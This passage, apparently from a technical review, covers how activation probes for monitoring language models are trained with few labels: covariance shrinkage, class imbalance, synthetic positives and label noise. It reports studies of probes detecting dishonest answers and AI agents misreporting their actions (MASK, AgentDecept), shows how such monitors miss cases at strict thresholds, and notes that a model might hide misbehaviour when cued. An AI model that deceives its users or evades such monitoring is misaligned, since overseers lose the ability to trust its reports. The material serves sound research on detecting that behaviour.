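| 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.29 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.3 |
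| 1 (difference of means) | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

Even a little shrinkage has a large effect because it mainly affects the smallest variances, which a small sample underestimates most.

Ledoit and Wolf published a formula in 2004 that calculates a from the training data. It minimises the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix:

a = min(1, V/D)

D = ‖S − mI‖² / d

V = Σᵢ ‖uᵢuᵢᵀ − S‖² / (n²d)

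Each uᵢ is an example minus its class average, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. D measures how far the sample covariance S is from the simple matrix. V estimates the sampling error in S from how widely the individual examples' contributions scatter around S. If D is 8 and V is 2, a is 0.25. With four times as many examples, V falls to about 0.5. D includes the same sampling error, so it falls to about 6.5, and a falls to about 0.08.

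The formula needs no validation data, so it is useful when labels are scarce. But it is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, and the value of a that does this may not give the best probe.

Many people instead use a ridge, which adds a constant r to every variance. S + rI gives the same family of directions up to a scale factor, with a = r/(r + m), so the effect of a given r depends on m. Sadeghi and Becker found that m was about 0.01 at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A ridge of 1 therefore gives almost exactly the difference of means in Llama (a = 0.99) and almost no shrinkage in Gemma (a below 0.0003).

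The L2 penalty plays a similar role in logistic regression. When its strength λ is large, w is short and every predicted probability stays near one half. With balanced classes, setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives approximately

w = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (8λ)

So a strong penalty also leads to the difference of means. As the penalty approaches zero, the probe approaches the maximum-margin direction, which depends on the few training examples nearest the boundary.

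If small samples favour the difference of means, trained probes should outperform it as the number of labels grows. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. Logistic regression clearly beat the difference of means with 3,200 training examples from Twitter, but only slightly with 384 from Reddit. However, the two datasets differ in more than size, and the researchers first reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, which is itself strong regularisation.

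### Do neural-network probes win only because linear ones are badly fitted?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that researchers have mistaken poor covariance estimates for a need for complex probes. They trained probes to separate factual from hallucinated answers, using answers that came with the benchmarks. These are averages over three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three datasets:

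| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |

Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the penalised logistic regression. These three probes are all linear, so evidence about non-linearity has to come from the neural network, which never differed from the penalised logistic regression by more than 0.002 on any combination of model and dataset.

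A non-linear probe can seem better than a linear one only because the linear probe was regularised too weakly. In another comparison, on instruction-tuned models, a neural network had an AUC of 0.950, while logistic regression had 0.935 with scikit-learn's default penalty (C = 1). With a penalty a thousand times stronger (C = 0.001), logistic regression reached 0.957.

One dataset in the experiments had about 3,300 training examples, fewer than the activations' 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. In one test, Lee and colleagues rescaled the activations so that all directions had equal variance before fitting the logistic regression. The AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, which is consistent with the rescaling magnifying noise in directions where the sample showed little variance.

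In the same study, with 200 or fewer training examples, logistic regression on the full activation did worse than partial least squares discriminant analysis, which first compresses the activation to a few directions chosen for their relationship with the label. The first of these directions is the difference of means. With 500 or more examples, logistic regression did better.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the covariance explanation by giving LDA far more data. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's own answer to a trivia question, and trained probes to detect whether the appended word matched the answer's actual correctness. They fitted LDA first on 20,000 examples and then on all 1.22 million, each time at the layer that did best in validation:

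| Probe | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, 20,000 examples | 0.557 | 0.599 |
| LDA, all examples | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| LDA, all examples, tuned shrinkage | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| Neural network, all examples | 0.687 | 0.732 |

The extra data closed 41% of the gap to the neural network for Llama and 25% for Qwen, so covariance error explains part of the gap. With that data, the Ledoit-Wolf value of a was below 0.0001 at every layer, so shrinkage had almost nothing left to correct. Full shrinkage lowered validation AUC from between 0.61 and 0.77 to between 0.52 and 0.65. In their version, full shrinkage divides each number's mean difference by that number's own variance and ignores all correlations, so it is not quite the difference of means.

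The 1.22 million examples carry less information than the same number of independent examples would, because they come from 20,000 questions with up to 32 sampled answers each. Both the Marchenko-Pastur range and the Ledoit-Wolf formula assume independence, which may be why tuning on separate questions gave much more shrinkage for Llama, between 0.01 and 0.3. Even the tuned value raised the AUC by less than 0.01, so covariance error can hardly account for the remaining gap.

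The labels are a better reason for caution. A positive example is either a correct answer followed by "True" or a wrong one followed by "False". If the activation held just one feature for correctness and another for the appended word, a neural network could detect whether they matched, but no linear probe could. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may be doing this. Their result therefore shows that a non-linear probe can still outperform a linear one when the covariance is estimated well, but it doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' findings on ordinary labels.

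### HERALD with 100 examples

The clearest test of shrinkage on a small training set is in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), which introduces HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts based on LDA. HERALD has an LDA direction for each layer and scores the prompt's last token along each one. A tiny neural network then classifies the prompt from how the score changes with depth. Mohammad and Bayazıt compared four ways of inverting the covariance matrix. The results are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

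| Covariance matrix | Full training set (Llama-3.1-8B) | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Variances only, correlations ignored | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit-Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |

In Mohammad and Bayazıt's results, some regularisation is essential, but the choice between the three regularised versions matters much less. All three beat the raw inverse by 26 points or more. At 100 examples, the fixed ridge is 2.1 points ahead of Ledoit-Wolf, although they write that Ledoit-Wolf has a particular advantage with few samples, where the alternatives underperform.

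The size of the ridge may explain its lead. If the 100-example scores also come from Llama-3.1-8B, as a matching score elsewhere in the paper suggests, a ridge of 0.01 is about equal to the average variance that Sadeghi and Becker measured in that model. That would make *a* equal to about 0.5. This could be a good value for 100 examples, but if so it was reached by luck, because the same ridge would have no effect in Gemma.

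The raw inverse's score on the full training set is suspicious, because LDA directions learned from more than 10,000 examples did worse than random directions, which scored 77.2. A numerical failure seems more likely than ordinary estimation error, which shouldn't do that much damage with so many examples. The score at 100 examples is easier to believe, because the matrix then has no inverse.

### An exact failure with equal numbers per class

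Few-example experiments usually draw the same number of examples, k, from each of L classes. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, proves that this standard design breaks some methods in a family called KLPCDA, which compresses embeddings before classifying them. (An embedding is a vector that a model produces to represent a whole text.)

These methods describe within-class variation with a matrix W that has one row and one column per example. With equal class sizes, the block of W for each class is

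(1/L)(I − 11ᵀ/k)

where 1 is a column of k ones. Multiplying by the bracket subtracts the class average from each example. Doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once, so the bracket's eigenvalues can only be 0 or 1. The whole matrix W therefore has the eigenvalue 0 exactly L times and 1/L for all the rest. With 77 classes and five examples of each, that means 77 zeros and 308 copies of 1/77, whatever the texts are.

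All the information about differences between class averages lies in the directions where W is zero. The original software discarded this information because it inverted W with a truncated pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and drops the others. Two of the seven methods then give all the remaining directions the same score, and a third works with a matrix of zeros, so rounding errors determine the outcome. Running the same computation on a different number of processor threads changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and by up to 57 for the method with the zero matrix.

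Ordinary probes don't have this flaw. Logistic regression and nearest centroid, which assigns a text to the class with the closest average, gave identical results with any number of threads. Replacing the truncation with a ridge removed the flaw from the KLPCDA methods, and the ridge version beat the best original one in 45 of 48 settings. When a direction has no sample variance, the data provide little information about its true variance. The pseudo-inverse gives such a direction no weight, a bare inverse gives it unlimited weight, and a ridge gives it a large but finite weight.

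The 48 settings combine four datasets, three embedding models and 2, 3, 5 or 10 examples per class. The datasets are Banking77 (77 kinds of customer request), CLINC150 (150 kinds of request), TREC (six question types) and AG News (four news topics). Qu also compared shrinkage LDA with logistic regression and nearest centroid, which for two classes scores texts along the difference of means. The best choice depended on the embedding model. On E5-Mistral, which is built from a text-generating language model like those that probes monitor, shrinkage LDA won in all 16 settings, by an average of 3.1 points over logistic regression and 7.1 over nearest centroid. On BGE-large, an encoder that reads text in both directions, shrinkage LDA lost to nearest centroid in all 16. Reducing E5-Mistral's 4,096 dimensions to BGE-large's 1,024 didn't remove the difference, so the number of dimensions is not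 the cause.

Some of Qu's other findings held only on the two datasets with many classes. On those, fine-tuning an embedding model on pairs of examples (SetFit) always beat training small add-on matrices with a new classification layer (LoRA). On TREC and AG News, the better method depended on the number of examples, and the two datasets showed opposite trends. Qu also withdrew earlier advice on which KLPCDA method suits few classes, because it relied on the faulty truncation. With the ridge, that method beat a simpler related one by 7.3 points on the many-class datasets but only 1.2 on the others.

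The number of classes also matters when applying these results to a yes-or-no probe, because shrinkage LDA estimates the covariance by pooling the within-class variation of all classes. With five examples per class, it has 308 independent deviations from the class averages on Banking77, 16 on AG News and only 8 with two classes. A two-class probe therefore has much less data for estimating the covariance at the same k, and none of the four datasets covers that case.

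### Asking the model a question first

Regularisation makes better use of the labels, but it can't supply knowledge of the task. The language model often has that knowledge already. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, use it through what they call prompted probing:

1. Take the text to be checked and add a question after it, such as whether the passage contains violence, with an instruction to answer yes or no.
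2. Run the language model on the whole prompt.
3. Save the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer.
4. Train a logistic regression on these activations as usual.

The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at the last token, where the probe reads it, so a small training set may be enough to find the direction.

The two OpenAI researchers tested this with GPT-4o on four tasks, which were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They varied the number of training examples and kept the classes balanced. Prompted probes generally did best when examples were few, which was also when they beat ordinary last-token probes by the most. With many examples, they performed about as well as SAE probes that took each latent's maximum over the text. The SAE probes also beat ordinary last-token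 probes overall, but the ordinary probes had no attention pooling, as in the comparison that Kantamneni and colleagues corrected.

Asking the model the question directly, without a probe, is a strong baseline when labels are few. Tillman and Mossing did this by comparing the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as answers, which takes no training examples. With enough data, probes of all kinds could outperform this baseline, and on factual errors they were much better. Combining the two worked about as well as the better one alone. The baseline could probably improve, since the researchers put little effort into the wording and didn't let the model reason before answering.

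In Tillman and Mossing's moderation experiments, putting up to 32 labelled examples into the prompt did not help, and it tended to hurt on harassment and violence. Their texts often ran to hundreds of tokens each, which may have made the prompts too long. With two or three examples per class, Qu found that the same approach clearly beat SetFit and LoRA on TREC and AG News.

Ordinary probing adds almost no computation, but prompted probing requires the model to process the text again with the question added. Placing the question only at the end reduces the extra computation, because several monitors can share the processing of the text and each run only the part for its own question. This worked almost as well as putting the task both before and after the text. Prompting also raises a safety concern, because a model disposed to hide its misbehaviour might react to the question, a cue that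 an ordinary probe doesn't give.

### Choosing settings without a validation set

The difference of means has no settings to tune, and Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage computes its own from the data. This is a strong argument for both when there are only two or three examples per class, because cross-validation, the usual way to choose settings, can fail completely at this size. With two examples per class, Qu's procedure trained on one example from each class and validated on the other. A single example per class has no within-class variation, so every ridge value got the same score and the procedure defaulted to the middle value in its list.

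With somewhat more data, cross-validation works but is noisy. By a standard formula that Hai and Li use, the AUC of a useless probe on n₊ positives and n₋ negatives has a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12·n₊·n₋))

For ten of each, this is 0.13. Small differences between candidate settings are then mostly luck, but trying a few very different penalties is still worthwhile. Qu found that logistic regression was three to four points less accurate in every setting with the default C = 1 than with C chosen by cross-validation within the few training examples.

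Another option is to reuse a value of C that worked on larger datasets. Lee and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing both arrived at C = 0.001 for raw activations, on different models and tasks. In scikit-learn, the penalty per example is λ = 1/(2Cn). At C = 0.001, λ is about 0.15 for 3,300 examples and 5 for 100, so the same C moves the probe towards the difference of means when data are scarce. The right C also depends on the scale of the activations. Lee and colleagues first rescaled each activation dimension to have a variance of 1, and without that step the same C may give a penalty that is far too weak or too strong. Setting a ridge as a multiple of the average variance m similarly accounts for scale.

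The layer is easier to choose in advance. Tillman and Mossing found the best results at about 75% of the model's depth, while Sadeghi and Becker chose 44% and came within 0.004 of the best layer's AUC on average. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the exact middle layer reached 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer. Averaging the predictions of separate probes on all layers gave 0.944, which is 0.008 below the best layer, so someone with no labels to spare can skip choosing a layer.

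## A handful of positive examples and thousands of negatives

The small training sets discussed so far had few examples of either class. Someone who monitors a model for rare misbehaviour usually lacks only positives, and training on equal numbers of each class would mean discarding nearly all the records of normal behaviour. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (later retitled *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*), Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether keeping those records gives a better probe. Positives made up as little as 0.06% of their data (1 in 1,751), compared with a minimum of 5% in the imbalance sweep over 113 datasets.

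### Spam emails and dishonest answers

The first task was to tell spam from legitimate emails in the Enron-Spam dataset, using Gemma-2-9B's activations at layer 20. The second used MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama-3.3-70B first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed. Another prompt pushes for a false answer, for example by saying that the user's boss gave a different year and that the model must agree. The probes had to detect dishonest answers from Llama's activations at layer 50.

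The probes trained on 1 to 150 positives, with either an equal number of negatives (the balanced condition) or 1,750 legitimate emails or 340 honest answers (the imbalanced condition). Tyagi and Heimersheim tested three kinds of probe (linear, SAE and cosine similarity), each with four pooling rules, and an attention probe. The cosine similarity probe compares an activation's direction with the average positive and the average negative, so it resembles the difference of means, which they did not test. They fixed all settings in advance, because someone with three positives can't set any aside for validation.

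These are the changes from balanced to imbalanced training, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC at 1 to 10 positives:

| Test data | Positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
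| SMS spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives clearly helped on data like the training data when there were only 1 to 10 positives. With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUC nearly disappeared, although recall on MASK still rose by about four points.

The SMS rows come from probes trained on Enron emails and tested on text messages. Their results are mixed at best, which is not very surprising. Every extra negative was another Enron email, and more examples of legitimate corporate email may not help a probe much in recognizing legitimate text messages.

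Picking the five best probes makes the averages somewhat optimistic, because someone with three positives could not know which five to pick. Attention probes, for instance, had a lower AUC in the imbalanced condition but often reached high recall after balanced training. The paper mentions class weights only for the linear and SAE probes, so the 1,750 negatives may have outweighed the few positives when the attention probe was trained.

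The spam task is also easier than it looks. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test whether a probe can find information the language model already has, so they kept only emails that the model classified correctly when prompted. Prompting would therefore get a perfect score on these emails. The experiment measures how many positives a probe needs to find such information, but it can't show that a probe is better than prompting.

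### Why more negatives help, and where the help stops

The difference-of-means probe makes the gain easy to calculate. Suppose the activations of both classes have variance s² along some direction. The estimated difference between the class averages then has a sampling variance of

s²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is 0.4s². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.2006s², and with unlimited negatives it would be 0.2s². So the extra negatives roughly halve the variance and can do no more. Ten positives and ten negatives would do equally well.

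The variance also falls by almost half with 100 positives, from 0.02s² to 0.0106s², so this formula alone doesn't explain why the gain in AUC disappears. What matters is how large the error is compared with the distance between the classes. Let Δ be that distance in units of s, let k be the number of directions in which activations vary, and let v = 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. If the variance is the same in all k directions, the average scores of the two classes differ by about Δ², and the variance of scores within a class is about Δ² + kv. For Gaussian classes this gives

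AUC ≈ Φ(Δ² / √(2(Δ² + kv)))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. With the invented values Δ = 3 and k = 100, the results are:

| Positives | Negatives | v | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.973 |
| 100 | 1,750 | 0.011 | 0.978 |

The extra negatives raise AUC by 0.06 with five positives and by 0.005 with 100, which is close to the pattern in the experiments. With 100 positives, the probe is already near 0.983, the best possible AUC for these values.

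Logistic regression can behave in much the same way. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) studies classifiers with far more dimensions than examples and equal noise in every direction. In the paper's approximation, the maximum-margin solution gives every training example of a class the same weight. For two classes and a freely chosen intercept (the constant b in the score), the formula reduces to the difference of means.

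Most of the benefit comes from the first few negatives per positive. With r negatives for every positive, the variance is (1 + 1/r)s²/n₊. Going from one to ten negatives per positive lowers the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.1, and going to 25 lowers it only to 1.04. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a similar result for logistic regression with many more examples than dimensions. The error in the weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positives, however large the whole dataset is. In one simulation with 100,000 examples, about 400 of them positive, keeping only as many negatives as positives noticeably increased the error. Keeping a tenth of the negatives, about 25 per positive, was almost as good as keeping them all. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result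 to non-linear models.

More negatives can still improve the covariance estimate, if the probe uses one. With five examples of each class, the within-class covariance matrix S has a rank of at most 8. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, its rank can reach 1,753. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so S still has no inverse and LDA still needs shrinkage, but the data cover far more directions. The extra negatives only help if they vary in roughly the same way as the positives, because five positives provide very little information about their own covariance.

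Logistic regression makes the same assumption when negatives are extremely plentiful. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, showed that as the number of negatives grows without limit, the intercept goes to minus infinity while the weights settle at a finite value. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, extend this to other loss functions. For logistic regression, the limit depends on the positives only through their average x̄. If the negatives are Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀, the limit is

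w = S₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀)

This is LDA with the covariance of the negatives alone. Glasserman and Li show that the limiting w is the best classifier for a worst case, in which the positives follow whichever distribution with mean x̄ is hardest to tell from the negatives. Guarding against that case reduces performance if the real positives form a tight cluster. The theorem also requires the negatives to surround the positives in every direction. 1,750 points cannot do this in 3,584 dimensions, so the theorem is only a rough guide for probes.

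Some negatives are much more informative than others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 against randomly sampled tokens, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score. A deception probe could similarly fire on honest mistakes or fiction, and adding a thousand more routine conversations as negatives would not reveal this.

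### Class weights, resampling and the intercept

With five positives among 1,755 examples, logistic regression can reach a low loss by giving every example a low probability of being positive. People usually try to fix this by changing the loss, the data or the intercept.

Class weights multiply each example's loss by a number that depends on its class. The "balanced" option in scikit-learn, which Tyagi and Heimersheim used, sets this number to n/(2n_c), where n is the total number of examples and n_c is the number in the class. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive has a weight of 175.5 and each negative about 0.5, so the two classes have equal total weight.

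Resampling copies positives or drops negatives. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues point out in *Restoring balance* (2024) that copying every positive 350 times gives the same loss as giving it a weight of 350. Copying at random is slightly worse because some positives get more copies than others. Wang calculates that this can raise the variance of the weights by up to 25%. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that a weighted loss worked better than weighted sampling.

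Dropping negatives wastes data, but it is common in probing. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, downsampled to equal classes so that a probe could not achieve high accuracy by always predicting the majority. But the study used AUC, which doesn't have this problem, to test whether a probe trained on one part of a citation worked on another. In Loffredo and colleagues' calculations for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, dropping negatives until the classes matched was never the best way to restore balance.

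Correcting the intercept leaves the weights alone. If positives made up a share π of the training data and make up a share π′ in use, the corrected intercept is

b′ = b + log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π))

If a probe was trained on equal classes and now monitors traffic with one positive in 1,000, its scores are all too high by 6.9. Subtracting 6.9 changes a message's score from 3 to −3.9, and its probability from 0.95 to 0.02. This correction is valid only under prior probability shift, where only the class proportions change. It can make probabilities realistic, but it can't change the AUC or the recall at a fixed false positive rate, because every score moves by the same amount.

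Class weights and resampling can change the AUC, but only by changing the direction of w. At two extremes they have little or no effect on it:

- With no penalty and more dimensions than examples, logistic regression drifts towards the maximum-margin direction whatever the class weights are. Mor and Carmon cite several studies in which reweighting and resampling had little effect for this reason.
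- With a very strong L2 penalty and a free intercept, w is proportional to the difference of means. Class weights change its length but not its direction.

Between these extremes, weights can matter, because they change how much worse the probe fits one class in order to fit the other better. Imbalance affects the intercept most, as Loffredo and colleagues note, so a probe that never flags a message may still rank messages well and need only a lower threshold.

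Glasserman and Li cite a result that, without class weights, an L1 or L2 penalty shrinks the probe's weights to zero as the imbalance grows. Under an L2 penalty the probe can still rank texts, because the direction of w approaches the difference of means as w shrinks. An L1 penalty can set every weight to exactly zero, which leaves the probe unable to rank texts.

The penalty also complicates the comparison in the main experiment, because the two conditions differed in regularisation as well as in data. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept C at 1, so the penalty per example, 1/(2Cn), was 0.05 for ten examples and 0.0003 for 1,755. Stronger penalties worked better in most of the earlier studies on raw activations, so the weaker penalty probably made the imbalanced probes worse, if it had any effect. They also ran the comparison with C chosen on a separate balanced validation set, which deals with the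 problem but uses positives that someone with only a handful of them would not have.

For LDA, rebalancing changes the pooled covariance S. With very few positives, S is almost entirely the covariance of the negatives. With classes of equal size, S is the average of the two classes' covariances. Using this average gives the highest AUC of any linear probe when the classes are Gaussian. According to *Matrix sketching for supervised classification with imbalanced classes* (2019), simulations by Xue and Titterington in 2008 found that rebalancing raised the AUC only slightly, but Xue and Hall proved in 2014 that it can often raise the AUC in the Gaussian case. Rebalancing gives more weight to the covariance of the positives, but five positives provide very little information about it.

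Advice to train on balanced classes often comes from situations where the total number of labels is limited. With 100 labelled texts, 50 of each class give a variance of 0.04s² for the difference of means, while 5 positives and 95 negatives give 0.21s². *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) studied this choice with decision trees, and balanced training was in the best range for AUC on 19 of 26 datasets. When the number of positives is fixed and negatives are freely available, adding negatives lowers the variance given by the same formula.

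### Positives written by a language model

Since the number of positives sets the limit, Tyagi and Heimersheim tried to generate more. They gave GPT-4o-mini one to ten real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure. The model wrote up to five at a time, with all its earlier emails in context. A script rejected batches that contained duplicates.

For the five best probes, doubling the set by adding one synthetic email per real one worked best. It raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. The caption of the corresponding figure gives tripling the set as the best choice, possibly because it describes an average over all 13 probes. A modest number of synthetic emails helped in both cases, while 10 or 20 times the original number gave worse results, especially when there were very few real emails.

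A simple model explains why the benefit runs out. Synthetic emails reduce the sampling error of the positive average, but they also shift it towards the average of GPT-4o-mini's emails. If that average lies a distance c from the true one, and a share q of the positives is synthetic, the shift is qc. Doubling the number of positives with synthetic emails makes q 0.5. A twentyfold increase makes it 0.95, at which point the real emails have little effect on the average.

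Every synthetic email was also a positive, so GPT-4o-mini's writing style predicted the label. A probe could learn to detect the style instead of spam, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect their probes began to overfit to it. Generating legitimate emails with the same model might remove this spurious correlation, but they didn't try it.

Cosine similarity probes got much worse with large amounts of synthetic data, as expected for a method that relies on class averages, but SAE probes kept improving even at 10 and 20 times the original number of examples. On text messages, three to five times the original number tended to help.

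Spam is a favourable case for this method because GPT-4o-mini was surely trained on a great deal of it. Even so, the researchers found that some of the synthetic emails were very similar to each other. A model asked to imitate three incidents of a new kind of deception would have much less relevant training data, and people would find it harder to judge the quality of the imitations.

### Larger models needed fewer positives

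Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positives to reach the same performance, and the difference was greatest with 1 to 10 positives. By the AUC formula above, this would happen if the activations for spam and legitimate email were further apart in larger models, relative to the scatter within each class.

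The trend has exceptions. On text messages, some smaller models did better than larger ones. For example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model outperformed the 4-billion-parameter one. The study also used only one layer per model, so the choice of layer could explain part of any difference between models.

### From a false positive rate to a number of false alarms

Half the examples in Tyagi and Heimersheim's test sets were positive. On such a test set, if a probe catches 50% of positives at a 1% false positive rate, 98% of its alarms are correct. Positives are much rarer in real traffic. If 100,000 messages include 100 positives, the same probe catches 50 of them but also flags 999 of the 99,900 negatives, so fewer than one in twenty of its alarms are correct.

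The share of alarms that are correct is the precision. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give the general formula:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of positives in the traffic, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. For p = 0.001 and R = 0.5:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
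|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 83% |

The table is optimistic because it holds recall fixed, while raising the threshold to reduce false alarms normally lowers recall too. Even a precision of 4.8% is useful in a first filter, because a slower check then has to process only 1,049 messages instead of 100,000. However, that check cannot recover the 50 positives that the probe missed.

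AUC does not reveal this problem because, unlike the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), it does not depend on the share of positives. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to find factual errors in the reasoning steps of Qwen2.5-7B. The probe had nearly the same AUC on medical exam questions (0.739) and biology questions (0.727), but its PR AUC fell from 0.567 to 0.432. Random guessing has a PR AUC equal to the share of positives, and the methods that did no better than guessing on biology scored about 0.22, so errors were probably rarer there.

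Plentiful negatives also help in setting the threshold. For a 0.05% false positive rate, the threshold depends on the 50 highest-scoring negatives if there are 100,000, but on less than one if there are only 1,750. These negatives must be separate from the training set, because a probe usually gives lower scores to negatives it was trained on. AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate don't depend on the class proportions, so measuring them doesn't require a balanced test set like the one Tyagi and Heimersheim used to keep the comparison fair, and extra negatives make the threshold more precise.

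Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, provide a striking example of a high AUC with low recall. Their benchmark gives AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and puts them under pressure to misreport what they did. The team replayed the agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic regression probes on its activations at layer 27. One probe looked for explicit false claims. On real runs by Gemini agents, 37 with such claims and 295 without, its AUC was 0.979. These are its results at different thresholds:

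| False positive rate per turn | Runs caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

An AUC of 0.979 is compatible with a recall of only 18.9% because false positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the area. A probe that caught no positives at false positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would still have an AUC of 0.99. With only 37 positives, a 95% interval for the recall runs from about 9% to 34%.

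The false positive rate in this table is per turn, while recall is per run, and runs average 16 turns across the benchmark. One high-scoring token is enough to flag a run, so more than 1% of honest runs could be flagged. The AUC limits how many, because it implies that a deceptive run scores below 2.1% of honest runs on average. The strictest threshold misses 81% of deceptive runs, and each of these scores below every flagged honest run, so at most about 2.6% of honest runs (2.1% / 0.81) can be flagged.

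## Wrong labels: the CoLA grammar dataset and what label noise does to a probe

AUC and recall both treat the labels as correct, so a wrong label counts against a probe that gets the example right. CoLA, one of the 113 datasets, illustrates the problem. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced CoLA, the first large-scale corpus of judgments about whether sentences are grammatical, with labels from examples in linguistics books and papers. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76 on this task. When they read the sentences that were labelled grammatical in CoLA but made the latent fire, many looked ungrammatical. Logistic regression on the raw activations also picked out such sentences.

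The team asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as the correct label. The vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. In the original check, most native English speakers had disagreed with CoLA on 13% of sentences.

They then trained three classifiers on CoLA's labels: logistic regression, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier that used only the one latent. All three were about as accurate as CoLA's labels when scored against the majority vote on held-out sentences. On the disputed sentences alone, the single-latent classifier did best, the SAE probe came second, and logistic regression was well behind.

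### What the disputed sentences can show

This result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it appears, because the comparison favours classifiers that fit CoLA badly. CoLA's label is wrong by definition on every disputed sentence, so a classifier that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would score 0% on these sentences, while random guessing would score 50%. Among classifiers with equal overall accuracy, those that do better on the disputed sentences must do worse on the others. If a classifier has an overall accuracy of 75%, the same as that of CoLA's labels, and an accuracy of a on the disputed quarter, it must agree with CoLA on a share 1 − a/2 of all sentences. That share is 90% when a = 0.2 and 80% when a = 0.4.

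A poor fit may still help here, because a classifier with one latent learns only a weight and a threshold and can hardly learn CoLA's individual labelling errors, while logistic regression has 3,584 weights to fit them with. But this does not seem to be a general advantage, since SAE probes did not gain on average in the sweep with randomly flipped labels.

The reference labels are also doubtful because they come from language models. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical, but most readers reject it at first, and a language model may too. Gemma's activations and the three judges' votes could both reflect how unusual a sentence is compared with ordinary training text. The latent would then agree with the judges even where they are wrong and the linguists are right.

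If 13% of CoLA's labels were wrong and the majority vote were independently wrong on 16% of sentences, the two would disagree on about 25% of sentences, as observed. But CoLA's label would be the wrong one in only 44% of those cases. Human judgments of this kind also vary a lot. For *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart of CoLA, the majority of human judges agreed with only 79.5% of the labels on a sample of 200 sentences. The CoLA experiment is good evidence that some labels are wrong, but 25% is probably an overestimate.

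### Random flips shorten the difference of means

Suppose half the examples are positive and every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong. The examples labelled positive are then a mixture of true positives (a share 1 − ρ) and true negatives (a share ρ), and the examples labelled negative are the reverse. Their averages are:

- Labelled positive: (1 − ρ)μ₁ + ρμ₀
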